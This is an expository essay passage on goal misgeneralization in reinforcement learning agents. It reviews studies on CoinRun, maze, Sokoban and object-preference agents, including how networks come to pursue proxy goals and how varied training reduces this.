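A sceptic can go further and argue that anything can be said to have a goal. For any behaviour, one can write a reward function that it maximizes, such as one that gives a point for each move the agent actually makes. Even a falling stone can be said to maximize its closeness to the ground. If everything has a goal in this sense, then saying that an agent pursued the wrong goal adds nothing to saying that it looked competent and scored badly.

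An agent with a goal should find another route when something blocks its usual one, whereas an agent with only a habit carries on regardless or breaks down. The difference matters because the claim that goal misgeneralization is more dangerous than a capability failure depends on the agent being able to adapt in this way. If the agent has only a reflex that happens to look competent in one kind of level, its failure is much closer to an ordinary bug.

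### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the question into a calculation. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanics and explaining it by beliefs and desires. They call a system a "device" when it is described by a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, and an "agent" when it is described by what it optimizes. Any system can be described both ways, so the question is which description explains its behaviour better.

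A thermostat is a borderline case of having a goal, because the mechanical description "heat when it is too cold" and the goal description "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network is a clearer case. It can play Go well by reacting to the current position without searching ahead, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So the CoinRun network could have a goal even though it only reacts to the current picture.

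Langosco and colleagues base their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this idea. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did. They define two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

Here R ranges over possible rewards and d over possible rules. The weights η are priors, which express how plausible an observer finds each reward or rule before seeing any behaviour. The term p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that something pursuing R, perhaps with occasional mistakes, would produce τ, and p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that the rule d would produce it. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the test environment is low and, on average over its trajectories there, p_agt is greater than p_dev.

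A prior over reward functions partly answers the objection that some goal can be found to fit any behavior. A reward function tailored to one trajectory is one of an enormous number of equally contrived ones, so a sensible prior gives it very little weight.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They allowed only the balloons as goals, and only rules that depend on the kind of cell ahead and the last move, which still leaves about 280 trillion rules (4²⁴). The device description fitted much better when the triangle ran in circles. It also fitted better when the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, although an onlooker might have said it wanted to avoid walls. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as likely. The advantage was even larger when the triangle took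 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a simple rule of this kind would be unlikely to get there.

### What the published numbers mean

Langosco and colleagues tested their definition on four kinds of path in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They report the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation. The difference between the two numbers gives the likelihood ratio, which the last column works out using natural logarithms:

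| Path | −ln p_agt | −ln p_dev | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions: to the usual goal square | 5.7 | 20.8 | About 3.6 million to 1 for an agent |
| Goal misgeneralization: to the old goal square after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | About 8 million to 1 for an agent |
| Capability failure: random moves from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | About 20 to 1 for a device |
| Robust: to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | About 490 million to 1 for an agent |

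For the misgeneralizing path, the difference is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9, and e^15.9 is about 8 million, so an observer who began with even odds should be almost certain that the agent description is better. For the capability failure, the difference is 3 in the other direction, and e³ is about 20. The published probability that this path comes from an agent is 0.0674, or odds of about 14 to 1 against. Rounding in the 72 and the 69 could explain the discrepancy.

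However, the capability failure is not evidence of a habit. Fifty moves chosen at random from four options have a negative log-probability of 50 × ln 4, or about 69. The device description therefore does no better than chance, and the agent description does slightly worse.

A program generated these paths, not a trained network. For the misgeneralizing path, the team chose the shortest route to the square where the goal used to be, to match the behaviour of the trained maze agents. The test shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but not how it would classify the CoinRun agent. Running right and jumping over obstacles looks a lot like turning at walls, so the sceptic could reasonably expect the device description to fit that agent well.

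The answer would also depend on the priors. Suppose the list of possible goals were a million times longer, with equal weights, and none of the new goals explained the misgeneralizing path. Each goal's weight would fall by a factor of a million, which would add 13.8 to the agent's score and shrink its lead from 15.9 to 2.1, or from 8,000,000:1 to about 8:1. The choice of possible rules matters too. In this test, a device detects only the kind of cell ahead of it, while an agent has access to its own position. Rules that used position could describe the path more closely, but there would be far more of them, so each would get less weight.

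Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Orseau and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. If the observer has unlimited computing power, describing an agent as a device takes only a fixed amount of extra description, because a program that works out the agent's best actions is itself a device. Whether something counts as an agent therefore depends partly on the observer.

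### Could the agent have gone for the coin?

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without using priors. The agent must be capable of the intended task, in the loose sense that it could do the task after a little tuning. Its behaviour must also be consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well without tuning. When choosing their examples, they also require the other goal to be a non-trivial task on which the model scores nearly as well as possible.

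Reaching the end of a new CoinRun level is clearly a non-trivial task. It is harder to establish that the agent is capable of getting the coin. Both teams produced agents that seek the coin by varying its position from the start of training. This shows that the network design can learn to seek coins, but not that an agent that already runs past them could quickly learn to do so. Still, the agent is probably capable of getting a coin that is on the screen ahead of it, though perhaps not one that is behind it and out of view.

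Even if the CoinRun agent meets this definition, a sceptic can still argue that it has only a habit, because a reflex can produce behaviour consistent with a goal. Telling the two apart requires a closer look at what the agent responds to.

### The wall that the agent runs through

Langosco and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether the network had learned to run right, to reach the end wall or to get the coin. In the first, they examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic seems to have learned to predict reward from the surroundings in which the coin used to appear.

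They then made the end wall permeable, and the agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. If the actor, the part that chooses actions, were seeking states the critic rated highly, the agent should have stopped there or gone back after passing through.

The actor and the critic share an image-processing network and train together, but the actor learned to move right while the critic learned to value the end wall. This is probably because they have different tasks. The critic has to predict reward, and in training, a picture of the end wall was a good sign that reward was near. The actor has to choose between actions, and moving right was nearly always the best choice. Taking the coin ended the episode, so the agent had no experience of reaching the wall and having to stop there.

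Langosco and colleagues point out that this kind of mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the reward were correct and the critic had learned the true value of every situation, because the actor might still pursue something else.

For CoinRun, I think this result favours habit over goal, because the agent did not stop, as it would if it were heading for a destination. "Hold right" explains its behaviour at least as simply as a goal of getting as far right as possible. Telling these two explanations apart would require a level in which the agent has to go left for a while to end up further right. CoinRun provides little opportunity for this, but mazes often require such detours.

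### Inside a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside one of the 15 maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Each network was trained with the cheese placed at random within a region of the upper right corner, ranging from a single square to 15 by 15 squares. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the 3.5-million-parameter network trained with the 5 by 5 region.

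The networks trained with the two smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the corner, but this one often did. Mini and colleagues tested it in about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. In the rest, it either went to the corner instead or reached neither.

Whether the agent would reach the cheese was partly predictable. A simple statistical model used three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, both in steps and in a straight line. It predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese. Nearby cheese attracted the agent more. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context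 affects which one it pursues.

If the agent's only goal were to reach the cheese quickly, its behavior would depend on the number of steps and not on the straight-line distance, since it cannot walk through walls. Mini and colleagues suspect that both distances influence this agent, so that nearby cheese attracts it even when the route is long, which would look more like a reflex. The evidence is thin, though, because removing the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese from their model of the agent's behavior lowered the model's accuracy only to 81.7 percent.

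Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network, which about halfway through represents the maze as 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. They found 11 channels whose high values follow the cheese when it moves. To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the numbers in them with numbers from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 percent if it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely, though not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

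Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by changing a single number. They set one point in one of the 11 channels to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 numbers at that stage of the network unchanged. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this works, they calculated a normalized path probability:

$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t},$$

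where the actions a_i lead from each square s_i to the next along the shortest path, and t is the number of steps. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities of taking each correct step. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, with the cheese removed, the average was 0.647 after an edit to one channel and 0.695 after an edit to all 11.

These figures are not success rates. If each step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the whole path only about 1.3 percent of the time, though it could deviate and still arrive.

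The control was also incomplete. Redirection worked less well for targets far from the route to the upper right corner. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the team did not find. Mini and colleagues also replaced the values of the 11 channels with values from another maze, and averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. The change was 1.26 percent when the cheese was in a random place in the other maze and 0.88 percent when it was in the same place in both. They call this difference somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese.

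A sceptic could object that these channels record where the cheese is, which is perception rather than a goal. This objection has some merit. Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to seek the cheese, but this often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from view. Adding the vector did not make the agent seek cheese more.

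Still, a fixed habit does not explain the redirection well. Walls differ between mazes, so the same edited value has to produce different movements in each, and the agent often reached the right area. The network appears to have learned a general way to reach marked locations, including some the experimenters chose. That is a substantial part of what people ordinarily mean by having a goal.

### Planning in Sokoban

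None of this shows that the maze agent considers possible routes before it moves. There is better evidence of planning in agents trained from scratch on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with no built-in search procedure or model of the game. Its network has a memory and processes its internal state three times before each move. The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

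To look for plans, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. For each square, one kind of probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted how the agent would move onto the square. These probes did far better than probes given only the puzzle. The predicted moves usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting.

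Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and added signals to the network that marked the short route as unused and the start of the long route as part of the plan. In levels where the agent had to walk one of the routes, it took the long one and solved the level in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on which layer of the network they changed. Where it had to push a box along one, the figure was 56 to 81 percent. Random signals of similar size succeeded only 4 to 34 percent of the time on average. This is strong evidence that the plans influence behaviour. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples of the agent starting to form an unworkable route and then replacing it.

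Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain in more detail how a similar network does this. Of the network's 96 main channels, 59 store planned movements. When the team erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the rate of solved levels dropped by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen planning channels reduced it by 41.3 percent.

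The network builds a plan by extending routes one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that stop a route. These values can also spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that an alternative can emerge. When routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Using this knowledge, Taufeeque and colleagues made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, which let the agent solve a level of 40 by 40 squares although it had trained only on 10 by 10 levels. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks trained with different random seeds.

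Training from scratch can produce more than reflexes, but this does not mean that the CoinRun agent plans. A lack of foresight does far more harm in Sokoban than in CoinRun, and the main Sokoban networks have a memory that the CoinRun network lacks. Memory may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a more ordinary image-processing network trained on Sokoban. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

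Neither study tested whether its agent had learned a wrong goal. The evidence of planning and the evidence of goal misgeneralization therefore come from different agents, and together they don't show that a CoinRun agent plans a route past the coin.

### Several goals, but no single objective

The phrase "the goal it learned" is misleading for the maze agent, because the network sometimes seeks the cheese and sometimes the corner. This also affects how the formal test would classify the agent. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, a triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. The negative log-likelihood of this path is 64.5 for a device and 92.1 for an agent with one fixed goal, so the device description fits much better. But for an agent that may switch goals, it is only 30.3, which is the best fit of the three. Langosco and colleagues' test did not allow for switching,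 so a test like theirs, which assumes a single goal, could classify a policy like the maze agent's as a device.

There is also no evidence that any of these networks contains one explicit objective that it uses to compare plans, as Hubinger and colleagues imagined for a mesa-optimizer. The Sokoban network comes closest, since it represents the targets and builds routes to them. But its preference for good routes seems to lie in the same weights that extend and erase them, and neither Sokoban study identifies a separate objective that scores the finished plans. In the maze network, Mini and colleagues found signals for the cheese and a way to strengthen the agent's tendency to go to the corner, but no single quantity that the network uses to weigh the cheese against the corner.

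We can therefore reasonably say that the maze agent has goals, if the word covers several tendencies that depend on the situation. The case for a goal is weaker for the CoinRun agent, and "a habit of moving right" may be the better description. Consistent choices across many pairs of objects would be further evidence that an agent has stable preferences.

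## Which wrong goal does an agent learn, and can it be predicted?

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal. They thought a proxy might be easier because it depends on simpler features, suits the biases of the network and its training method, or is denser, meaning the agent achieves it more often.

In CoinRun and in the maze with cheese in the corner, the proxy seems simpler than the intended goal, since the agent can head in the same direction or to the same place in every level without recognizing a coin or a piece of cheese. The maze with the yellow line tests whether the network's biases favour colour or shape. For keys-and-chests, Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because collecting them is a less sparse goal than opening chests.

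The argument from density has two weaknesses. Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent that plays the training levels well collects only about one key for each chest it opens. Keys collected probably far outnumber chests opened only early in training, when the agent picks up keys but doesn't manage to use them. The experiment also didn't vary the frequency of keys while holding everything else fixed, so it can't show that density was the cause.

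The argument from simplicity did not include a measure of simplicity. "Go right" does seem simpler than "get the coin", but that is easy to say after seeing the result. If the agent had gone for the coin, one could have said that a bright object is a simpler target than the end of a level that is still off screen.

### A measure of simplicity

Simplicity can be defined by how many settings of the network's weights produce a given behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post from 2022, argues that training is more likely to find a simple goal because it constrains fewer of the weights. Similarly, in a three-dimensional space, fixing one coordinate leaves a surface, which is easier to run into than the line left by fixing two. In Monster Gridworld, for example, more weight settings should produce "collect shields and apples" than "collect apples, and collect shields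 while there are monsters". The post offers no experiment, and a commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) developed a similar idea into a theory and tested it. The paper measures a policy's performance by its regret G, the gap between its expected reward and the best possible. It measures the policy's complexity by the local learning coefficient λ, which describes how quickly the volume of nearly equivalent weight settings shrinks as their performance is required to be closer to the policy's. A low λ means that many nearby settings do almost equally well.

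The theory describes an idealized learner, which keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it after each episode. After n episodes, this learner favours regions of weights where the quantity

$$F \approx nG + \lambda \log n$$

is low. Early on, a simple policy can beat a better but more complex one. As n grows, regret counts for more, and the learner switches to the better policy when

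$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta G},$$

where Δλ is the extra complexity of the better policy and ΔG is the regret it avoids. If both policies earn full reward on every training level, as in standard CoinRun, ΔG is zero and the simpler one stays ahead however long training lasts.

To see whether ordinary training behaves like this, Elliott and colleagues trained agents to find cheese on an open grid of 11 by 11 squares. The cheese was in the top left corner in 40 percent of levels and at a random place in the others. The agents typically went through three stages, and the table gives the average complexity estimates over 25 agents:

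| Stage | What the agent does | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| First | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| Second | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 |
| Third | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret dropped sharply and the complexity estimate jumped at each change of stage. Stopping training during the second stage would have produced an agent that pursues the corner.

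The estimates also suggest roughly how long a proxy might last. Going from the second stage to the third adds about 203 to λ. If the corner policy's regret were, hypothetically, 0.01 higher, the idealized learner would switch after about 252,000 episodes. With a difference of only 0.001, it would need about 3 million. The difference becomes small when levels that distinguish the two goals are rare, a situation that *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also identifies as dangerous.

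These episode counts don't apply directly to real training. Elliott and colleagues say the relationship between their idealized learner and ordinary gradient-based training is still an open question. They also chose the settings that most often produced all three stages. When they raised the discount factor from 0.98 to 0.99 with the same mix of levels, the second stage never appeared.

Still, this is better evidence for the simplicity argument than the original experiments, because the measure of complexity does not depend on intuition. Researchers can't yet use it to predict which proxy an agent will learn, since estimating λ for a policy requires a network that has already learned that policy.

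### A preference that depends on a colour channel

It is not obvious whether colour or shape is the simpler feature. Colour is there in the pixels, while a network has to learn to recognize a shape, so one might expect agents to pursue colour. The agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line seemed to confirm this. To investigate why it chose the gem, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

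The original test had a flaw. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the picture made the line disappear completely about half the time, and the gem about a fifth of the time. The agent's 89 percent preference for the gem is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, because in many trials the agent could not see the line.

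Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with 5-by-5-square mazes, no dead ends and objects redrawn in pure colours. One training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. For most set-ups, they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the training levels. They tested each of these agents on the same 1,000 new levels.

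They also measured how often an agent touches an object by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object first about 20 percent of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80 percent of the time as a full preference for it. To check whether an agent had kept its skills, they counted the steps it took to reach either object. A trained agent took about four steps on average, and an agent moving at random took 96.

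Most of the agents trained on a yellow line strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. With a blue line, some no longer navigated well.

The explanation lies in how the agent receives colour, which is as three separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so the network can learn to find a yellow line through either the red channel or the green one. A green line looks exactly like a yellow line in the green channel, but on a black background it is invisible in the red channel, so an agent that relies on red detects only the gem. Both channels work equally well in training, so which one the agent comes to rely on is arbitrary.

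This doesn't explain why agents chose the red line so much less often than the green one, although the two cases should be symmetric. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the textured backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly spread over the three channels. When they retrained 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

The researchers then tested the explanation on these agents. An agent that prefers a green line to a red one is probably using the green channel, so it should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line, because yellow appears in the green channel and red does not. The agents' preferences between the two lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in their preferences between the gem and the red line. This supports the explanation but leaves 44 percent of the variation unexplained.

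Shape probably accounts for some of the remaining behavior. A yellow gem also appears in the green channel, so an agent that picks a green line over it must be responding to more than brightness in that channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where only the red channel shows anything. They expected no misgeneralization because the agents had no choice of channel. But when the agents were offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each, and the researchers could not explain why.

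### How much depends on the random seed

In the first experiments, the random seed made little difference to most agents' choice between a yellow gem and a red line, which suggested that inductive bias matters more than the seed. But agents that agreed in that test disagreed in the one with the green line, so consistent behaviour in one test does not show that agents have learned the same thing.

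To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line, which appears in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. They found several outliers:

- One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. No other agent in the 512 did this.
- Two agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel.
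- One agent did worse than random when both lines were red, green or blue, and was strongly attracted to purple lines.

If one seed in 512 produces a particular preference, a researcher who trains five agents has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. In most experiments on goal misgeneralization, researchers use only a handful of seeds, so they can identify the usual outcome but are likely to miss rare ones.

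### Preferences over many pairs of objects

An agent's choice between two objects reveals little about its preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young tested each agent on 276 pairs to see whether its choices were consistent with each other and how they depended on its training.

Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object in a maze of 8 by 8 squares with randomly placed walls. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for every other step. The objects were crosses, diamonds, plus signs or rings, in black, red or blue. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations for 3 million steps with PPO. They then made copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue at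 this stage because red and blue are each a single colour channel, so blue would have mirrored red.

This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. Brown and Young analysed the preferences of these 108 agents. For their predictive model, they added agents trained with a distractor, a second object that has no effect on the reward, for a total of 298. The test objects also included one new colour and two new shapes. For each pair of objects, they ran 100 episodes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

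They then checked whether every object could have a single score that explains an agent's choices. In this model, the probability of choosing object A over object B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}},$$

where s_A and s_B are the scores. The model demands a certain consistency. If an agent chooses A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C 73 percent of the time, it has to choose A over C about 88 percent of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. They predicted the more popular object correctly in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, leaving out near ties. This average covers the whole set of almost 300 agents.

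Training did not require this, since the reward depended only on reaching the training object, not on how an agent chose between other objects. The result is good evidence that the agents have stable preferences, but weaker evidence that they have goals in a richer sense, because a network that reacts more strongly to some pixel patterns than to others could produce equally consistent scores.

The scores also show that, on average, the training object's shape had more influence than its colour on what an agent went on to pursue. The cross had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Shape did not dominate for every object, however. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly attracted to diamonds.

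Brown and Young found that their agents trained in two stages kept preferences from the first stage, whether or not the two training objects shared a feature. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds.

When the two objects shared a feature, such as red, the agent valued that feature more than if it had appeared only in the second stage, and valued the new feature less. For example, an agent trained on a red object and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on a red cross. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change what the agent preferred, though Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the objects had nothing in common.

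### Does shape beat colour, or colour shape?

The agents in the earlier experiments mostly followed colour, but Brown and Young's mostly followed shape, which agrees with older work on image classifiers. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ritter, Barrett and colleagues showed a network an object along with two others, one of the same shape and one of the same colour. The network matched the first object to the one of the same shape 68 percent of the time on one set of pictures and 97 percent on another. The strength of this bias varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seed.

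The size of the objects may explain part of the disagreement. In the sampled levels of the original yellow-gem test, a visible object took up only one to four coloured pixels, which leaves very little shape to recognize. Brown and Young drew each object in a square of 16 by 16 pixels. But size can't explain all of the disagreement, because the shapes were also clearly visible in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze, and most agents there still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

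The particular colours and shapes seem to matter more. Brown and Young fitted a model to their data to estimate how strongly each feature drives an agent's preferences. The estimates are 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the ring and the plus sign, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Most shapes are stronger than any colour, but red and blue are stronger than the diamond. The walls are also black, which may be why agents trained on black objects relied on shape instead. In the other study, changing only the colour of the line also made many agents switch from the gem to the line.

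*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that changing the background or the objects' size affects how strongly image networks appear to be biased toward shape over texture.

It therefore seems best not to treat either result as a general rule. The two studies used different networks, objects and colours, and neither tested the other's objects in its own mazes. In both, the features an agent pursued depended on details of the picture that a designer would hardly think of as part of the goal.

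### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's preferences from a description of its training, without looking at the network. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, called latent variables, and simulates how training would change them.

The model describes each object by a list φ with one entry for each of the ten colours and shapes in the experiment. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and a 0 everywhere else. The latent variables form another list, w. A table of numbers S, called the saliency matrix, determines how much each latent variable contributes to the value of each feature. The value of an object is then

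$$v = \varphi \cdot S w,$$

and the predicted probability that the agent reaches the object when it is alone in the maze is p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).

To simulate a stage of training, the model adjusts w in small steps to increase

$$J = p + \tau\,h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The first term rewards reaching the training object. The second term, the entropy, is largest when p is one half, and it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. τ sets the weight of the entropy, so a larger τ represents a less effective agent.

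The direction of each step is the gradient of J:

$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v)\,p\,(1-p)\,S^{\mathsf T}\varphi.$$

Everything in front of Sᵀφ is a single number, so training on one object can move w only along the direction Sᵀφ. The movement stops when 1 − τv = 0, which means that the object has reached the value 1/τ. If w starts at w₀, it has to end at

$$w = w_0 + \left(\frac{1/\tau - \varphi\cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{\mathsf T}\varphi\rVert^2}\right) S^{\mathsf T}\varphi.$$

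The numerator is the value the object still lacks when the stage begins. The formula moves w₀ to the nearest point where the object's value is 1/τ. For a second stage, the same formula applies, starting from where the first stage ended. The formula holds for stages without a distractor and assumes that training runs until w stops changing.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces the effects that Brown and Young observed. Suppose the features are ordered red, cross, diamond, and S gives red a salience of 1 and each shape a salience of 2, with no interactions between features. Let 1/τ be 5, and let w start at zero.

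For a red cross, Sᵀφ is (1, 2, 0), whose squared length is 1 + 4 = 5. The object's predicted value is 5 too low, so the model adds 5/5 = 1 times this vector to w, which becomes (1, 2, 0). Multiplying by the saliences again gives a value of 1 for red and 4 for cross, which add up to the required 5.

Now the agent trains on a red diamond. Red already has a value of 1, so the object lacks only 4. The new direction is (1, 0, 2), again with a squared length of 5, and the model adds 4/5 of it. This brings w to (1.8, 2, 1.6), which gives the values in the middle row:

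| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The value of the cross stays at 4 because the second stage contains no crosses, so nothing lowers it. Red gets stronger because both stages reward it. The diamond reaches only 3.2, compared with 4 when the agent trains on it alone, because red already supplies part of the value that the second stage requires.

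After the second stage, a red diamond is worth 5 and a red cross 5.8. If both were in the maze, the model predicts that the agent would go to the cross about 69 percent of the time, even though it was most recently trained on red diamonds. Its performance in the second stage would not reveal this preference as long as no cross appeared.

Brown and Young point out that their model resembles the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning, which describes a similar effect called blocking. In blocking, an animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

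### How well the predictions work

The real saliency matrix also includes interactions between features. Training on crosses, for example, lowers the value of rings. With these interactions, the model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young chose them to make the predicted choices as close as possible to the observed ones. They measured the remaining error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions, and compared several models:

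| Model | Error when fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same model, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same model, ignoring all but the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

For comparison, fitting a separate value for every feature to each agent's observed choices gives an error of 0.125 over the full set. The model achieves most of this accuracy from a description of the training alone. It does almost as well on agents left out of the fitting, with an error of 0.153. The right-hand column is a harder test because the fitting included no two-stage agents, but the model's predictions were still much better than chance.

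The comparison strongly supports the claim that earlier training matters, since ignoring the first stage raises the error considerably. The evidence that order matters is much weaker. A model given the objects the agent trained on, but not their order, does almost as well on the full set, although the gap is larger in the harder test.

This may be partly due to the choice of training objects. Of the 96 two-stage combinations without distractors, 48 use objects that share no feature and eight use the same object in both stages, so one would expect order to matter much in only the other 40. In the simple example above, order would also make no difference if the objects shared no feature, because each stage would change different entries of w. However, Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not fully capture the order effects they observed.

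They also acknowledge that they tested one kind of network, one training algorithm and one family of mazes, with at most two stages of training. The salience estimates in particular may not hold for other kinds of network. They ran each training sequence with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show why this matters. Averages over many related agents should be fairly reliable, because one unusual seed has little effect on them, but a surprising preference in a single agent could be due to chance.

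The method needs a list of the features an agent might care about, along with the measured preferences of similar agents. In these mazes, the list is easy to write because the experimenters drew every object. In CoinRun, someone would first have had to think of "further to the right" as a feature an agent could value.

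## Can more varied training prevent the wrong goal?

When training rewards two goals equally, inductive bias determines which one the agent learns. The obvious remedy is to add levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour, so that the reward determines this instead. Langosco and colleagues tested this in CoinRun by training agents that differed in how often the coin appeared at a random place rather than at the end of the level. With randomly placed coins in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents ran past the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced this further.

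The remedy worked because the researchers knew which feature to vary. Only the coin's position could separate reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level, so more standard levels, with the coin always at the end, would not have helped.

Shah and colleagues moved the coin a short way in most training levels, rather than a long way in a few, by placing it at random within the last 20 percent of the level. The agents then collected coins anywhere in the test levels, including places where no training level had had one.

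The wrong goal was harder to remove in the maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the corner had by then become an unreliable guide. In a five-by-five region, for example, the cheese is in the exact corner in only one level out of 25 if every square is equally likely.

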